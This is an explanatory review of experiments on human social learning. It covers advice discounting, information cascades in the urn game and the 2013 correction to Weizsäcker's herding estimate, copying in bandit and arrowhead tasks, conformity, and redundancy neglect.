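In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants received feedback after every judgment and saw how confident the advisor was. In a second experiment, the researchers also told them how they compared with the advisor. Participants adapted sensibly to different kinds of advisor, but they discounted advice from all of them, including those who were as accurate as they were, and missed an average of 13 percent in accuracy gains. Overestimating their own ability relative to the advisor's did not cause the discounting.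 Uncertainty about the advisor can't explain it either, because it persisted when participants had information about the advisor.

A weaker version of the objection still stands. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, a thesis chapter, argues that participants bring habits from a world in which trusting too easily can do great harm. It grants that they would earn more in these experiments if they took more advice. On this view, the habit of discounting advice may help people in everyday life even though it makes their answers worse in the laboratory. Our farmer has good reason to discount a fertilizer salesman's advice about the right dose, but much less reason to discount the advice of a neighbour who gains nothing if she uses too much.

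## Do people follow others' choices when the evidence says they should?

People usually follow others' choices when those choices are strong evidence, but tend to stick with their own information when the evidence for following is only moderately strong. Economists measure this with a guessing game that lets them calculate how strong each earlier choice is as evidence. The best-known estimate of this bias toward one's own information was published in 2010, and a 2013 correction made it considerably smaller.

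### The urn game

The Noisy Channel's *Information cascades revisited* (2012) describes the game as a classroom exercise. An experimenter puts an urn at the front of the room. It is equally likely to be urn A, with two red marbles and one blue, or urn B, with two blue and one red. Players come up one at a time, draw a marble, look at it in secret, put it back and tell the room which urn they think it is. In the laboratory, players earn money for a correct guess.

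Each marble is a private signal that is right two times in three, so a red one doubles the odds of A and a blue one halves them. Suppose the first player draws red. A is now twice as likely as B (odds of 2:1), so she guesses A, and everyone can tell what she drew. If the second player also draws red, the odds rise to 4:1 and he guesses A too. If he draws blue, the two marbles cancel out and either guess is equally good. The usual assumption is that a player in a tie goes by his own marble, so if the second player guesses A, everyone can infer that he drew red.

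Now the third player draws blue. She knows of two red marbles and one blue, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2:1 for A, and she should guess A despite her own marble. If she had drawn red, the odds would have been 8:1 and she would also have guessed A. Since she guesses A either way, the fourth player learns nothing about her marble. He knows of the same two red marbles, plus his own, so he should guess A whatever he draws. The same goes for every later player.

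This is an information cascade. *Excessive Herding in the Laboratory* (March and Ziegelmeyer, 2018) traces the idea to two 1992 papers, one by Banerjee and the other by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch.

The conclusion does not depend much on how players break ties. If the second player tosses a coin when the evidence is balanced, his guess of A is weaker evidence, and the odds for A are only 5:4 for a third player with a blue marble, but she should still guess A. If he always copies the first player in a tie, she learns nothing from his guess and faces a tie herself. He also has a good reason to go by his own marble in a tie. Duffy, Hopkins and colleagues (2019), in *Information choice in a social learning experiment*, point out that if earlier players sometimes make mistakes, a predecessor's guess is slightly less reliable than one's own signal.

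When the first two players agree, they are both wrong one time in five, and everyone after them then repeats the error. But a rational cascade is also easy to break, because the whole run of guesses is worth only two marbles, or odds of 4:1. Someone with a signal that is right six times in seven has odds of 6:1 on her side, and should contradict the run however long it is. (March and Ziegelmeyer found that people with signals this good often followed the crowd anyway.)

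### Thirteen experiments

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the first laboratory version of the game in 1997. In most rounds where the early guesses agreed, later players followed them against the evidence of their own marbles, as the theory predicts. Huck and Oechssler's *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (1999) reported another experiment, in which the rule "follow your own signal" explained players' guesses much better than rational calculation did.

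Most guesses fit both explanations, so it is hard to choose between them. The first two players should go by their own marbles anyway. The third player's marble conflicts with two matching guesses in only 22 percent of rounds, and in the rest her own marble is a good guide. Researchers therefore need many rounds to learn what people do when their own marble conflicts with earlier guesses.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, collected the data from 13 experiments and compared players' choices with the empirical benchmark, which depends on how often earlier players were right. He grouped the decisions in which players in the same experiment had seen the same earlier guesses and the same signal, then counted how often that signal was wrong. Suppose 50 players heard A twice and drew blue, and the urn was A in 32 of those cases. A player in that situation would have won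 64 percent of the time by guessing A, against her own marble, so following the others was the better choice.

When following others was better, players did so only 44 percent of the time. They were evenly split when the chance that their own signal was wrong reached 0.68, or odds of about 2:1. Someone who only wants to win should switch as soon as the odds pass 1:1. In the urn game, a third player with a blue marble faces odds of exactly 2:1 if her predecessors were careful, so by this estimate the average player would be undecided even though the choice is clear in theory.

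In a 2008 working paper, Weizsäcker reports that players earned 53 percent of the possible payoff in these situations, barely more than they would have earned by guessing at random. This figure understates how well they did. Random guessing wins half the time, so the 53 percent must be a share of the full prize, which even a perfect player often misses. Suppose that following others wins two times in three, and a player follows 60 percent of the time. She wins 53 percent of the prizes, which is 80 percent of what she would have won by always following.

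Players did better when the earlier guesses all agreed. Weizsäcker's online appendix shows that players early in a unanimous run mostly followed their own signals, while later players were fairly quick to go along with the earlier guesses. When the earlier guesses were mixed, players were much less likely to contradict their own signal, even when they should have.

### The correction

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2013) identified a flaw in Weizsäcker's method in a comment on his paper. The experimenters had told players how reliable the signals were and how likely each urn was, and a rational player would use those figures. Weizsäcker instead estimated them from what happened in each experiment, so luck in the draws affected his estimate of the best choice.

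Suppose that three first players draw blue, and by chance the urn is A for two of them. The method implies that all three should have guessed A, even though they had nobody to follow and a player's own marble indicates the correct urn two times in three. The 2012 working-paper version of the comment finds four experimental treatments in which the data imply a similarly absurd conclusion about first players. In such cases, a player who sensibly follows her own marble appears to be ignoring better evidence.

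To see how much this matters, Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated unbiased players, who judged the evidence correctly but sometimes slipped, more often when a slip would cost them little. These players should have been evenly split when their signal had a 0.5 chance of being wrong. Weizsäcker's method instead gave 0.56 if they slipped rarely and 0.66 if they slipped often, which is almost as high as the 0.68 he had found for real people.

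Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the true signal qualities. Their data covered 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people and overlapped with his by about 95 percent.

| | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that their signal was wrong when players were evenly split | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| The same figure as odds | 2.1:1 | 1.6:1 |
| Followed others when that was the better choice | 44% | 60% |

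The bias became smaller but did not disappear, and Ziegelmeyer and colleagues still confidently rejected the hypothesis that players judged the evidence correctly. However, players lost little through their mistakes. They earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have earned when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signal. Morin and colleagues' contrast between large losses from ignoring others and almost none from following them looks much weaker after this correction.

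Luck in the draws may not explain the whole difference between the two estimates. Weizsäcker's appendix separately analyzes situations that came up more than a hundred times, where luck matters much less. A straight line fitted to those choices puts the even split at about 0.66. But a straight line only crudely describes how people respond to evidence, and situations that common probably come mostly from the first few positions in a sequence.

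Weizsäcker does not seem to have published a reply, though the comment thanks him for suggestions that improved it. The comment also reports a single large experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the tendency to favour one's own signal nearly vanished. The bias seems to depend a good deal on how the experiment is set up.

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the bias against following others may be an artefact of the standard game. Following others is the best choice at most positions in a long sequence, so careless players will mostly err by not following. When they made players choose between seeing a signal and seeing earlier guesses, most players chose the guesses too early in the sequence.

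This is a fair objection to counting mistakes. If players follow others 60 percent of the time when they should, and their own signal 92 percent of the time when they should, the difference could come partly from carelessness and from how much was at stake. But carelessness doesn't explain why players are evenly split at 0.61, because careless but unbiased players would split evenly when the evidence is exactly balanced. Choosing which kind of information to see is also a different task from weighing both kinds, so people could choose to see others' guesses too often and still give them too little weight.

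### Do players allow for other people's mistakes?

As an earlier example showed, ignoring two predecessors who agree can be the best choice if they were careless enough. But in the urn game, the first two players would each have to guess against their own marble about a quarter of the time for a third player with a blue marble to do as well by guessing B as by following them.

Jacob Goeree and colleagues (2007) studied mistakes in longer sequences of guesses than Anderson and Holt had used. They analysed the results with a model called quantal response equilibrium. In this model, people make more mistakes when they have less to lose from them, and everyone knows how often others make mistakes.

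In this model, players continue to learn from one another during a cascade. After a run of A's, a player with a blue marble has less to lose by guessing B than a player with a red marble, so she is more likely to do it. Suppose that players with blue marbles guess B 30 percent of the time, while those with red marbles always guess A. Each further guess of A then raises the odds that the urn is A by a factor of 9/8, so six of them roughly double the odds. A guess of B reveals a blue marble. Goeree and colleagues called their paper *Self-Correcting Information Cascades* because a cascade on the wrong urn tends to break, which gives the group another chance.

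Mistakes alone can't explain why people follow others too little, because the empirical benchmark already includes them. Players who judged others' carelessness correctly would still split evenly at 0.5.

Goeree and colleagues also needed something more to explain their data. They concluded that people "overweight their signals, or, alternatively, underweight" what earlier choices reveal, as quoted in *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2018). A player who guesses B after two A's may trust her own marble too much or the earlier players too little, and her guess alone doesn't show which.

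### Doubting the person who disagrees

Asking people for probabilities can separate the two explanations. In *Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (De Filippis, Guarino and colleagues, 2018), 119 students in London judged whether an imaginary good was worth 0 or 100. Each drew a ball whose colour indicated the correct value about 70 percent of the time. The first player drew a ball and stated the probability that the good was worth 100. The second player saw this probability and stated their own, then drew a ball and stated another. Players earned more the closer their stated probability was to the truth.

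De Filippis and colleagues expressed each change of opinion as a weight. A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight of 2 means the player treated one ball as two. The median first player gave her own ball a weight of exactly 1, though individuals varied widely. This counts against the idea that people simply overrate their own evidence, since the median player did not do so when it was all she had.

Before drawing a ball, the median second player gave the first player's number a weight of 0.94, taking it nearly at face value. The weight was only 0.48 if the first player had been cautious and stated a number between 50 and 67. Yet even a 60 almost always revealed the colour of the first player's ball, because first players moved in the wrong direction only 3.5 percent of the time.

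The second player gave his own ball a weight of 0.96 when it agreed with the number he had seen and 1.70 when it didn't. Someone who has reached 70 percent and then draws a contradicting ball should go back to 50 percent, but with a weight of 1.70 he goes down to about 36 percent.

De Filippis and colleagues also had 36 students work alone and sometimes draw two balls in a row. These students gave the second ball a weight of 1.00 when it contradicted the first and 1.30 when it agreed. People therefore overweighted a contradicting ball only when it contradicted another person.

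Their explanation is that disagreement makes the second player doubt that his predecessor understood the task, so he discounts the number he had already accepted. This counts the same doubt twice. Suppose he would state 70 percent if he knew his predecessor was perfectly reliable, but states 65 because the predecessor may have made a mistake. If his own ball then points the other way, he should go down to 44 percent. Going down to 30 would mean treating the predecessor's number as worthless, although he has learned only that two balls differed, which often happens even when nobody makes a mistake.

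To test this explanation, De Filippis and colleagues asked the second players among another 56 students to state the probability that their predecessor had drawn a green ball. When the players had seen only the predecessor's number, their median answer was 90 percent for the colour it implied. Drawing a ball of the other colour should have lowered that to about 87 percent, but the most common answer was then 50 percent, as if they could infer nothing about the predecessor's ball from the number. When their own ball agreed with the predecessor's number, they changed their answers about as much as they should have.

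Doubt about other people's competence also explains why it matters who made a choice. In one of March and Ziegelmeyer's experiments, participants learned from computer players, which they knew would guess rationally. In another, they learned from people. Sixteen percent of participants relied too much on their own signals with computers, compared with 49 percent with people. Participants had underestimated how closely other people's guesses followed those people's own signals.

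### Discounting others, or counting them twice?

A longer sequence allows a test for redundancy neglect, an error that would have the opposite effect. People make this error when they treat opinions that rest on the same evidence as if they were independent. In the urn game, a fourth player who makes it thinks that three guesses of A mean three red marbles, even though the third guess reveals nothing about that player's marble. She is too confident in the crowd, and the problem gets worse as the sequence grows.

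In a 2021 experiment, Angrisani and colleagues tested redundancy neglect against what they call overconfidence, meaning trusting other people's reading of their signals less than one's own. They used the same procedure as De Filippis and colleagues, and some of the same data, but followed the sequences up to the tenth player. Everyone after the first player stated a probability before and after drawing a ball, so Angrisani and colleagues could estimate how much weight players gave to each earlier ball and to their own.

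The accounts predict different weights. Consider the fifth player in a sequence:

| | First player's ball | Second player's ball | Third player's ball | Fourth player's ball | Own ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect reasoning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strong redundancy neglect | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Milder redundancy neglect | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Overconfidence | Below 1 | Same | Same | Same | 1 |
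| Estimate from the experiment | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 0.5 | About 1 |

Under strong redundancy neglect, people assume that each earlier player's statement reflects only that player's own ball. The third player therefore counts the first ball twice, once from the first player's statement and once from the second's, which already took that ball into account. Each later player counts the first ball twice as many times as the player before.

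Overconfidence fitted the data best. Earlier balls had no more influence than later ones, and across all positions players gave each predecessor's ball a weight of 0.49 (margin of error 0.33 to 0.71), compared with about 1 for their own. Students who drew several balls themselves weighted them all about equally, so players discounted other people's evidence rather than older evidence in general.

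"Overconfidence" is a slightly misleading name for this result, since players did not overrate their own balls. They acted as if other players misread their balls about a quarter of the time, which would have justified a weight of 0.49. In fact, players moved in the wrong direction after seeing a ball only 6 percent of the time.

The model assumes that everyone applies the same discount and knows that everyone else does, which is unlikely to be exactly true. The estimated weight also fell from about 0.65 for players near the start to between 0.35 and 0.5 for most of those near the end. That difference could be due to chance, or people may trust a long chain of statements less than a short one.

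These weights agree surprisingly well with the results from simple guesses. If the third player in the urn game counts each of her two predecessors' red marbles as half a marble, they exactly balance her own blue one. She is then undecided when the true odds are 2:1 in favor of red, which matches Weizsäcker's estimate. The corrected figure of 1.6:1 implies a weight of about 0.6, which is within Angrisani and colleagues' margin of error.

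The discount cost players relatively little. First players, who had nobody to learn from, earned 96 percent of what perfect reasoners would have, because some misjudged their own ball. Players at the end of a sequence earned about 90 percent. If players had strongly neglected redundancy, their earnings would have fallen much further over the sequence.

People may also trust others more when the task is simple. In Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker's *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, each participant received a number and had to estimate the sum of all the numbers so far. When participants moved one at a time, the correct method was to add one's own number to the previous person's total, and 75 percent did this. The other 25 percent imitated too much, counting earlier numbers more than once. Angrisani and colleagues suggest that the easier task helped participants reason correctly and trust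 that their predecessors had too. Someone who sees a total of 12 needs to believe only that the last player added correctly, while someone who sees a stated probability of 70 percent has to believe that a stranger understood how strong the evidence from a coloured ball was.

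## Do people copy enough when they learn by trial and error?

When people can also try things out for themselves, most copy less than would be best for them. They copy more when copying helps more, but some never look at what others are doing, even when looking is free.

The urn game leaves out trial and error, because players get no feedback on their guesses until the end. Our farmer, however, chooses a dose of fertilizer every season and sees the resulting harvest. Researchers in cultural evolution use two main tasks to study this kind of learning.

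### Choosing between uncertain rewards

In a bandit task, people repeatedly choose between options that pay random amounts around different averages. One good payout is weak evidence that an option has a high average, so they have to try each option several times. In the social version, they can also see what other people chose, and sometimes what those people won.

*Applying evolutionary models to the laboratory study of social learning* (McElreath, Lubell and colleagues, 2005) reports several experiments of this kind in the United States. In one, according to Morin and colleagues, participants could look at information about others' choices for free, and following it would have improved their decisions. Twenty of the 55 participants never looked, and others looked only some of the time. In another, copying the majority was consistently the best strategy, but participants tended to rely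 on their own results.

Unlike those participants, most of the 70 students in Efferson and colleagues' 2008 experiment in Zurich had no results of their own to rely on. Thirty students, in groups of five, chose between red and blue and saw what they earned, but not what anyone else chose. The other 40 saw how many of the five had just chosen each colour and then made their own choice, but didn't learn what it paid. One colour paid about 38 points on average and the other about 30. Payouts varied so much that the worse colour would pay more than the better one in about a third of direct comparisons. Everyone played six blocks of 25 rounds, and the better colour was picked at random again for each block.

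The students who saw their own earnings chose the better colour about half the time at the start of each block, and this share rose by roughly 30 percentage points by the end. Following their majority was a simple and effective strategy for the other 40 students. If the accuracy of the five rose steadily from 50 to 79 percent, their majority was right 74 percent of the time on average, while someone who ignored them would be right half the time. Ignoring them would cost about 2 francs over the session, in which students earned 33 francs on average.

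Afterwards, 28 of the 40 students said they had tended to follow the majority, 11 said neither side, and one said the minority. On average, the 12 who did not report following the majority hardly responded to the others' choices, although they had no other information about the colours. Morin and colleagues describe them as ignoring those choices altogether. This slightly overstates the result, because the 12 differed a good deal and an average can hide people with opposite habits. The more strongly students followed the majority, the more they earned.

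Morin and colleagues count six bandit studies in which people clearly under-used social information and one with the opposite result. In one of the six, the experimenters announced which option had just paid best for most participants. The model that best described people's choices did not include the announcement.

### Designing an arrowhead

Choosing between two colours is much simpler than growing pineapples or making a tool, so Alex Mesoudi and the archaeologist Michael O'Brien designed a more complex task. Participants build a virtual arrowhead by setting its height, width, thickness, shape and colour. They take it on a "hunt", receive a score of up to 1,000 calories, and can change the design before the next hunt. A season usually has 30 hunts.

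The score depends on how close the arrowhead's height, width and thickness are to hidden target values. Each dimension has two good values, one better than the other, so there are eight good combinations, one of which is best. Suppose the best height is 70 and the other good height is 30. Someone who starts at 25 and keeps every small change that helps will stop at 30, because any further small change lowers her score. To reach 70, she would have to accept low scores on several hunts or copy someone who started nearer to 70.

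In *An experimental comparison of human social learning strategies* (Mesoudi, 2011), participants chose on each hunt whether to change their own design or copy the most successful person's design, a random person's design, the most common values or the average values. They changed their own design on 78 percent of hunts, copied the most successful person on 19 percent, and hardly used the other three options. Copying the most successful person was the best of the four ways to copy, but Mesoudi concluded that participants did it too little.

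A rate of 19 percent doesn't prove this by itself, since a person needs to copy a perfect design only once. Scores are better evidence. In Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015), *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, 76 British students did the task and could copy any of five earlier participants who had worked alone. Students who copied more often scored higher in all three seasons. If the reported slope is per hunt, as its size suggests, students who copied on ten more hunts in the second season scored higher by about 4 percent of the best earlier participant's total. Other differences between the students, such as how closely they watched the scores, may explain part of this.

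Copying should help most when trial and error gives little guidance. Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, give the example of a Windsor knot. Someone who gets nine of the ten steps right can't tell from the result how close they were. Acerbi and colleagues made a similarly harder version of the arrowhead task, in which a near miss often scored no better than a bad design. This lowered the score on the final hunt by 119 calories among 20 students who had to work alone, but by only 50 among 60 who could copy. Most of the 50-calorie drop disappeared once Acerbi and colleagues allowed for differences between the designs available to copy, one of which eventually earned the maximum score. Yet students copied only slightly more in the harder version, and still less than would have been best for their scores.

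People may also have good reasons not to copy. In another experiment, Mesoudi let participants charge others for a look at their designs. The best performers asked for an average of 2,500 calories, and participants almost stopped copying the most successful designs. If a copied design added 100 calories per hunt, recovering that price would take 25 hunts, so refusing to pay was often sensible. Morin and colleagues report a choice that is harder to defend. Participants chose feedback on their own hunts over a look at others' designs, although the designs would have helped them more.

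### When people copy more

Morgan, Rendell and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary basis of human social learning*, tested nine predictions from evolutionary models on 255 people, nearly all of them students at St Andrews. According to the models, people should copy more when:

- more people have answered
- those people agree with one another
- they are unsure of their own answer
- the task is hard
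- finding out for themselves is expensive
- they have had little practice
- the person they could copy has done well
- they have done badly themselves
- the other person has done much better than they have

Participants judged, for example, which of two sites held more apples, whether two drawings showed the same shape from different angles, or which of two tones was higher. In two of the four experiments, they answered, rated their confidence, saw other people's answers and then answered again. In the other two, they chose between examining the problem, which reduced their bonus, and seeing others' answers for free.

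Morgan and colleagues found support for all nine predictions, though some of it was inconsistent. In the shape task, participants were no more likely to give in to an opposing majority when more people had answered. Their own ranking mattered only in combination with the other person's, as poor performers were especially keen to copy good ones. Other adjustments were quite subtle. With practice, participants chose to see the answers of one or three people less often, but those of five people as often as before.

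*What is the extent of a frequency-dependent social learning strategy space?* describes an experiment in which participants who moved to a new group in a new environment conformed instead of relying on trial and error.

However, people can adjust how much they copy in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Morgan and colleagues' participants were right more often when they were confident, so it made sense for them to copy less then. But they relied on confidence more in the shape task than in the apple task, even though it was a poorer guide to accuracy there. In the apple task, an increase in confidence that raised the odds of being right by about 65 percent lowered the odds of switching to the majority's answer by about 40 percent. In the shape task, an increase that raised the odds of being right by only 25 percent lowered the odds of switching by more than half.

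The nine predictions are also about how copying differs between situations, so people can fit them and still copy too little overall. Suppose our farmer would do best to copy her neighbours' dose 80 percent of the time when her own trials are hard to interpret and 40 percent of the time when they are easy. If she instead copies it 40 and 20 percent of the time respectively, she copies twice as often when trials are hard, as she should, but only half as often as she should in both situations.

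### How conformist transmission can go with under-use

People can copy others too little even if they are conformist, meaning that their chance of copying the majority is greater than the majority's share of the group.

To measure conformist transmission, experimenters vary the share of people who have chosen an option, from none to all, and record how often participants then choose it. Unbiased copying appears on a graph as a straight diagonal line, and conformist transmission as an S-shaped curve that is below the diagonal when a minority chose the option and above it when a majority did.

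Like the visitors to Edinburgh Zoo, people can respond to larger majorities without being conformist. Suppose someone chooses red 40 percent of the time when 60 percent of others have chosen it, and 85 percent of the time when 90 percent have. She chooses red more often when the majority is larger, but in both cases less often than the others did. Efferson and colleagues explain that researchers therefore have to compare people's choices with the majority's share.

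Efferson and colleagues describe the curve with a number, D, which is 0 for unbiased copying and 1 for someone who always chooses the majority's option. For the 28 Zurich students who said they followed the majority, D was 0.38. The last column of the table again assumes that the accuracy of the five people they observed rose from 50 to 79 percent:

| How a student uses the five others' choices | Chance of choosing red if three chose it | Chance of choosing red if four chose it | Right choices on average |
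|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores them | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Unbiased copying (D = 0) | 60% | 80% | 64% |
| The 28 students (D = 0.38) | 75% | 88% | 68% |
| Always follows the majority (D = 1) | 100% | 100% | 74% |

The 28 students were conformist, since they chose the colour of a 60 percent majority about 75 percent of the time. But they had no results of their own to go on, so they would have earned more by following the majority every time. They got about three quarters of the possible benefit.

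The same can happen when people have an opinion of their own. Suppose our farmer and her twelve neighbours are equally reliable and judge a yes-or-no question independently. She should keep her answer if six neighbours disagree with her and switch if seven do. The ideal curve therefore jumps from never switching to always switching when just over half of the neighbours disagree, which is the most conformist curve possible.

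Morgan and colleagues' participants were far from this ideal. In the shape task, their switching followed an S-shaped curve only when they were unsure and saw many people's answers. Even then, a bare majority wasn't enough to make them switch disproportionately often. When Morgan and colleagues separated the effect of others' answers from that of the participant's own first answer, they found that others' answers had a conformist influence, but the first answer often outweighed it. They take this as a sign of bias towards one's own information. However, the researchers had made up most of the majorities that participants saw, so the experiment doesn't show how much accuracy people lost. Toyokawa and colleagues' slot-machine players similarly showed strong conformity but gave others' choices a weight of only about 0.3.

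### Do people copy more in other cultures?

Most of these participants were students in Western Europe or the United States, so under-use might be a Western habit. Mesoudi and colleagues gave the arrowhead task to the 76 British students, 70 Chinese students who had recently moved to Britain, 73 students in Hong Kong and 73 in Chao Zhou, a smaller city in mainland China. Their fitted models imply roughly these rates of copying:

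| Group | Season 1 | Season 2 | Season 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British students | 16% | 17% | 24% |
| Chinese students in Britain | 19% | 16% | 23% |
| Hong Kong students | 16% | 17% | 28% |
| Mainland Chinese students | 30% | 32% | 32% |

In the first two seasons, mainland students' odds of copying were more than twice those of British students. But among mainland students, those who copied more scored higher in both seasons, which suggests that mainland students also copied too little.

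In the third season the best design changed three times without warning. Theory predicts less copying when solutions go out of date, but three of the groups copied more and the mainland students copied as much as before. Mesoudi and colleagues suggest that people copied because they were uncertain. Copying was also less risky than in Rogers's model, because participants saw designs that others had used at the same point in the season, after the same changes.

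It is unclear why the groups differed. Questionnaire scores for individualism and collectivism did not predict who copied. Mesoudi and colleagues suspect that Western influence had changed the habits of the Hong Kong students and of those who had moved to Britain, most of whom came from China's largest cities. The study included only one mainland university, so the difference could also reflect something particular to Chao Zhou or its students. Other evidence suggests that people outside the West also copy too little. Mesoudi and colleagues cite a study in Bolivia with a similar result.

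How people make a living may also affect how much they copy. In *Subsistence styles shape human social learning strategies* (2017), Luke Glowacki and Lucas Molleman compared three populations from one ethnic group. Pastoralists, who depend on one another in their daily work, and city dwellers used social information much more than horticulturalists, who mostly relied on their own payoffs. The three populations had separated only recently, so the difference is unlikely to be old or fixed.

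### Learning whom to copy

Recent work suggests that people learn how much to copy in the same way they learn which option to choose, from the rewards they get. If our farmer copies a neighbour with a good harvest and then does well herself, she becomes more likely to copy successful people in future. In the six experiments in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (2025), 1,941 people adjusted their use of social information according to the rewards it brought. In simulations, the same process produced familiar strategies such as copying the majority and copying the successful, which earlier theories had treated as fixed rules.

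*Learning Together, Better, Faster* (Barfuss, Tittel and Mann, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how long this takes. Two simulated agents repeatedly choose between two options after each receives an unreliable signal, and the second to choose sees the first one's choice. The agents are not instructed to copy, but they learn to do so when their own signals are weak, and they earn up to 14 percent more than agents who learn alone. Agents with an accurate internal model of their environment learn about twice as fast together as alone. Agents without one take longer to finish learning together than alone, but they get close to a lone learner's final level about as quickly as the lone learner does.

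If people learn to copy by being rewarded for it, those who copy too little can keep doing so. The 20 participants in the 2005 experiment who never looked at others' choices had no chance to discover that looking would have helped.

### When to stop watching

A newcomer also has to decide when to stop watching others. In *When to stop social learning from a predecessor in an information-foraging task*, Suganuma, Naito and colleagues (2025) studied this with 185 students in Tokyo and a bandit task with 30 options, one of which had the highest average payoff. For the first 15 of 100 rounds, students watched a predecessor who had a 15-round head start, and they earned whatever the predecessor earned. They could keep watching until round 60, but once they stopped they couldn't return. The predecessor was a computer program that imitated an average human learner, though the students didn't know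 this.

At least half of the students stopped watching at the first opportunity, whether they saw the predecessor's choices, its rewards or both. Those who saw only its rewards tended to watch longer, which makes sense because they were being paid but had not learned which options were good. After they stopped watching, students who had seen only choices or only rewards did worse than the predecessor over the same rounds. Many of them would probably have earned more by watching longer, although they may have stopped partly out of boredom. Students who had seen both did about as well as the predecessor.

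Trying new options after watching had some benefits. Students who had seen only choices explored more than those who had also seen rewards, and in the last 40 rounds they chose the best option about as often as the predecessor did. Those who had seen both chose it less often than the predecessor. Suganuma and colleagues suggest that having better information at the start may have led some of them to settle too early for an option that was good but not the best.

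## When do people rely on others too much?

People rely on others too much mainly when many of the opinions they hear come from one source, when their own evidence is unusually good, or when the others know nothing useful. Few experiments create these conditions, which is one reason researchers rarely find over-reliance.

Morin and colleagues searched the research on five kinds of task: taking advice, choosing between uncertain rewards, designing arrowheads, guessing which urn is being used, and judging something, such as the course of an epidemic, from a set of cues and then hearing someone else's judgment. They found 45 studies in which people clearly gave others' information too little weight, or 49 if ambiguous cases are included. In their abstract, they count four studies that found otherwise. In the main text, they count three publications that found people relying on others' information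 too much or showing no bias, or five if ambiguous cases are included.

The review included only studies in which adults had both individual and social information and researchers broadly agree on what counts as good performance. Accuracy had to matter more than agreement, and seeing others' information had to cost little or nothing. The five tasks do not include line-judging experiments like Asch's.

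Morin and colleagues say that their review is "no quantitative proof". Counting studies doesn't show how large a bias is. They also left out studies that could have detected discounting but did not mention it, possibly because nobody had looked. Participants in some of those studies may have used others' information well, so the true balance may be less lopsided than 45 to four.

The choice of tasks probably matters more. In a typical advice experiment, the participant sees one estimate from someone about as good at the task as she is. The best weight to give that estimate is then around one half, so she can easily give it too little. Standard tasks seldom include a crowd of people who all repeat the same rumour.

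### Choosing a source

Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2021), in *Lone wolf or herd animal?*, designed an experiment in which people could just as easily rely on others too little as too much. They compare it to reading old reviews. A review praising a restaurant's chef may be out of date, while one praising a hotel's location is probably still right.

In one experiment, 144 students in Pittsburgh played a guessing game in groups of nine. In each round, every student received a private signal that was right 70 percent of the time and guessed whether the answer was X or Y. The answer then either stayed the same or switched, with a probability that everyone knew. Before guessing again, each student chose between getting a new private signal and seeing the others' earlier guesses.

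The majority of nine such guesses is right about 90 percent of the time. If the answer stays the same 90 percent of the time, following that majority in the second guess succeeds 82 percent of the time. (The majority can be right and the answer unchanged, or the majority can be wrong and the answer have switched.) If the answer stays the same only 60 percent of the time, following the majority succeeds 58 percent of the time, so a new signal is better. Everyone played 48 rounds of this 60 percent version and 48 rounds of one of the others:

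| Chance that the answer stayed the same | Success with a new signal | Success with others' earlier guesses | How often students chose the worse source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70% | 82% | 21% |
| 60% | 70% | 58% | 21% |
| 10% | 70% | 82%, by guessing the opposite | 21% |

On average, the students leaned neither way, but individuals differed widely. About 19 percent chose the private signal in more than three quarters of all rounds, and about 17 percent chose the others' guesses that often. Seventeen students picked the same source all 96 times, although they saw after every round what they would have learned from the other source. Only 31 students always chose the better source.

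Students who always chose the same source, whether others' guesses or private signals, should make a correct second guess about 70 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for perfect play. In practice, those who favoured others' guesses could expect to be right 69 percent of the time, and those who favoured private signals 66 percent. The second group did worse partly because they more often guessed against the information they had chosen.

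Few students copied blindly. When the answer usually switched, those who looked at the others' guesses went against the majority 96 percent of the time, as they should have. Students made more mistakes in choosing which information to look at than in using it.

These results show that a general dislike of learning from others doesn't explain why people under-use social information. But students saw only one source at a time, so the game doesn't show how they would have weighed the two together.

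In *Conformity in the lab* (Goeree and Yariv, 2015), participants chose to see either a private signal or the choices of earlier participants who had not seen a private signal. Those earlier choices contained no information, yet participants asked to see them 34 percent of the time. Of those who asked, 88 percent followed them.

Suppose a private signal is right 70 percent of the time. Someone who gives it up to copy uninformed people lowers her chance of being right to 50 percent, so she is relying on others too much by any benchmark. When Goeree and Yariv multiplied the payment by five, participants still chose the uninformed people over the signal nearly half the time.

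Some participants may not have understood that the earlier choices carried no information. Goeree and Yariv asked people to explain their behaviour in their own words, and had an assistant classify the answers by how confused they seemed (*Appendix for "Conformity in the Lab"*, 2014). Confusion matters for their question of whether people enjoy conforming, but it matters less for accuracy, because someone who copies uninformed people by mistake loses as much accuracy as someone who copies them for enjoyment.

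An earlier experiment, *Herding, social preferences and (non-)conformity* (2007), found no such taste for conformity. It resembled the urn game, but nobody had any private information. Participants did not tend to copy one another, and many deliberately did something different. The results may differ because Goeree and Yariv's 88 percent figure covers only people who had asked to see others' choices, and they may have been the ones who already wanted to follow.

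### Hearing one source many times

Suppose an agricultural officer is right 67 percent of the time about whether the rains will come early, and six farmers repeat his forecast to another farmer. She should be 67 percent sure that it is right. But if she thinks that each of the six reached it independently and is as reliable as the officer, she will start from even odds, double them six times to get 64 to 1, and be more than 98 percent sure. If she has also seen a sign of her own that is as reliable as the officer but points the other way, she should be undecided. If she treats the six reports as independent, she will still be 97 percent sure of the officer's forecast.

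Eyster and colleagues tested this error, called redundancy neglect, with their task of adding up everyone's numbers so far. When people moved one at a time, double counting did only mild harm. Participants earned 76 percent of the maximum, compared with the 71 percent they would have earned by ignoring everyone else. Even those who added correctly ended up with sums that were too extreme, because the totals they built on already contained other people's double counting.

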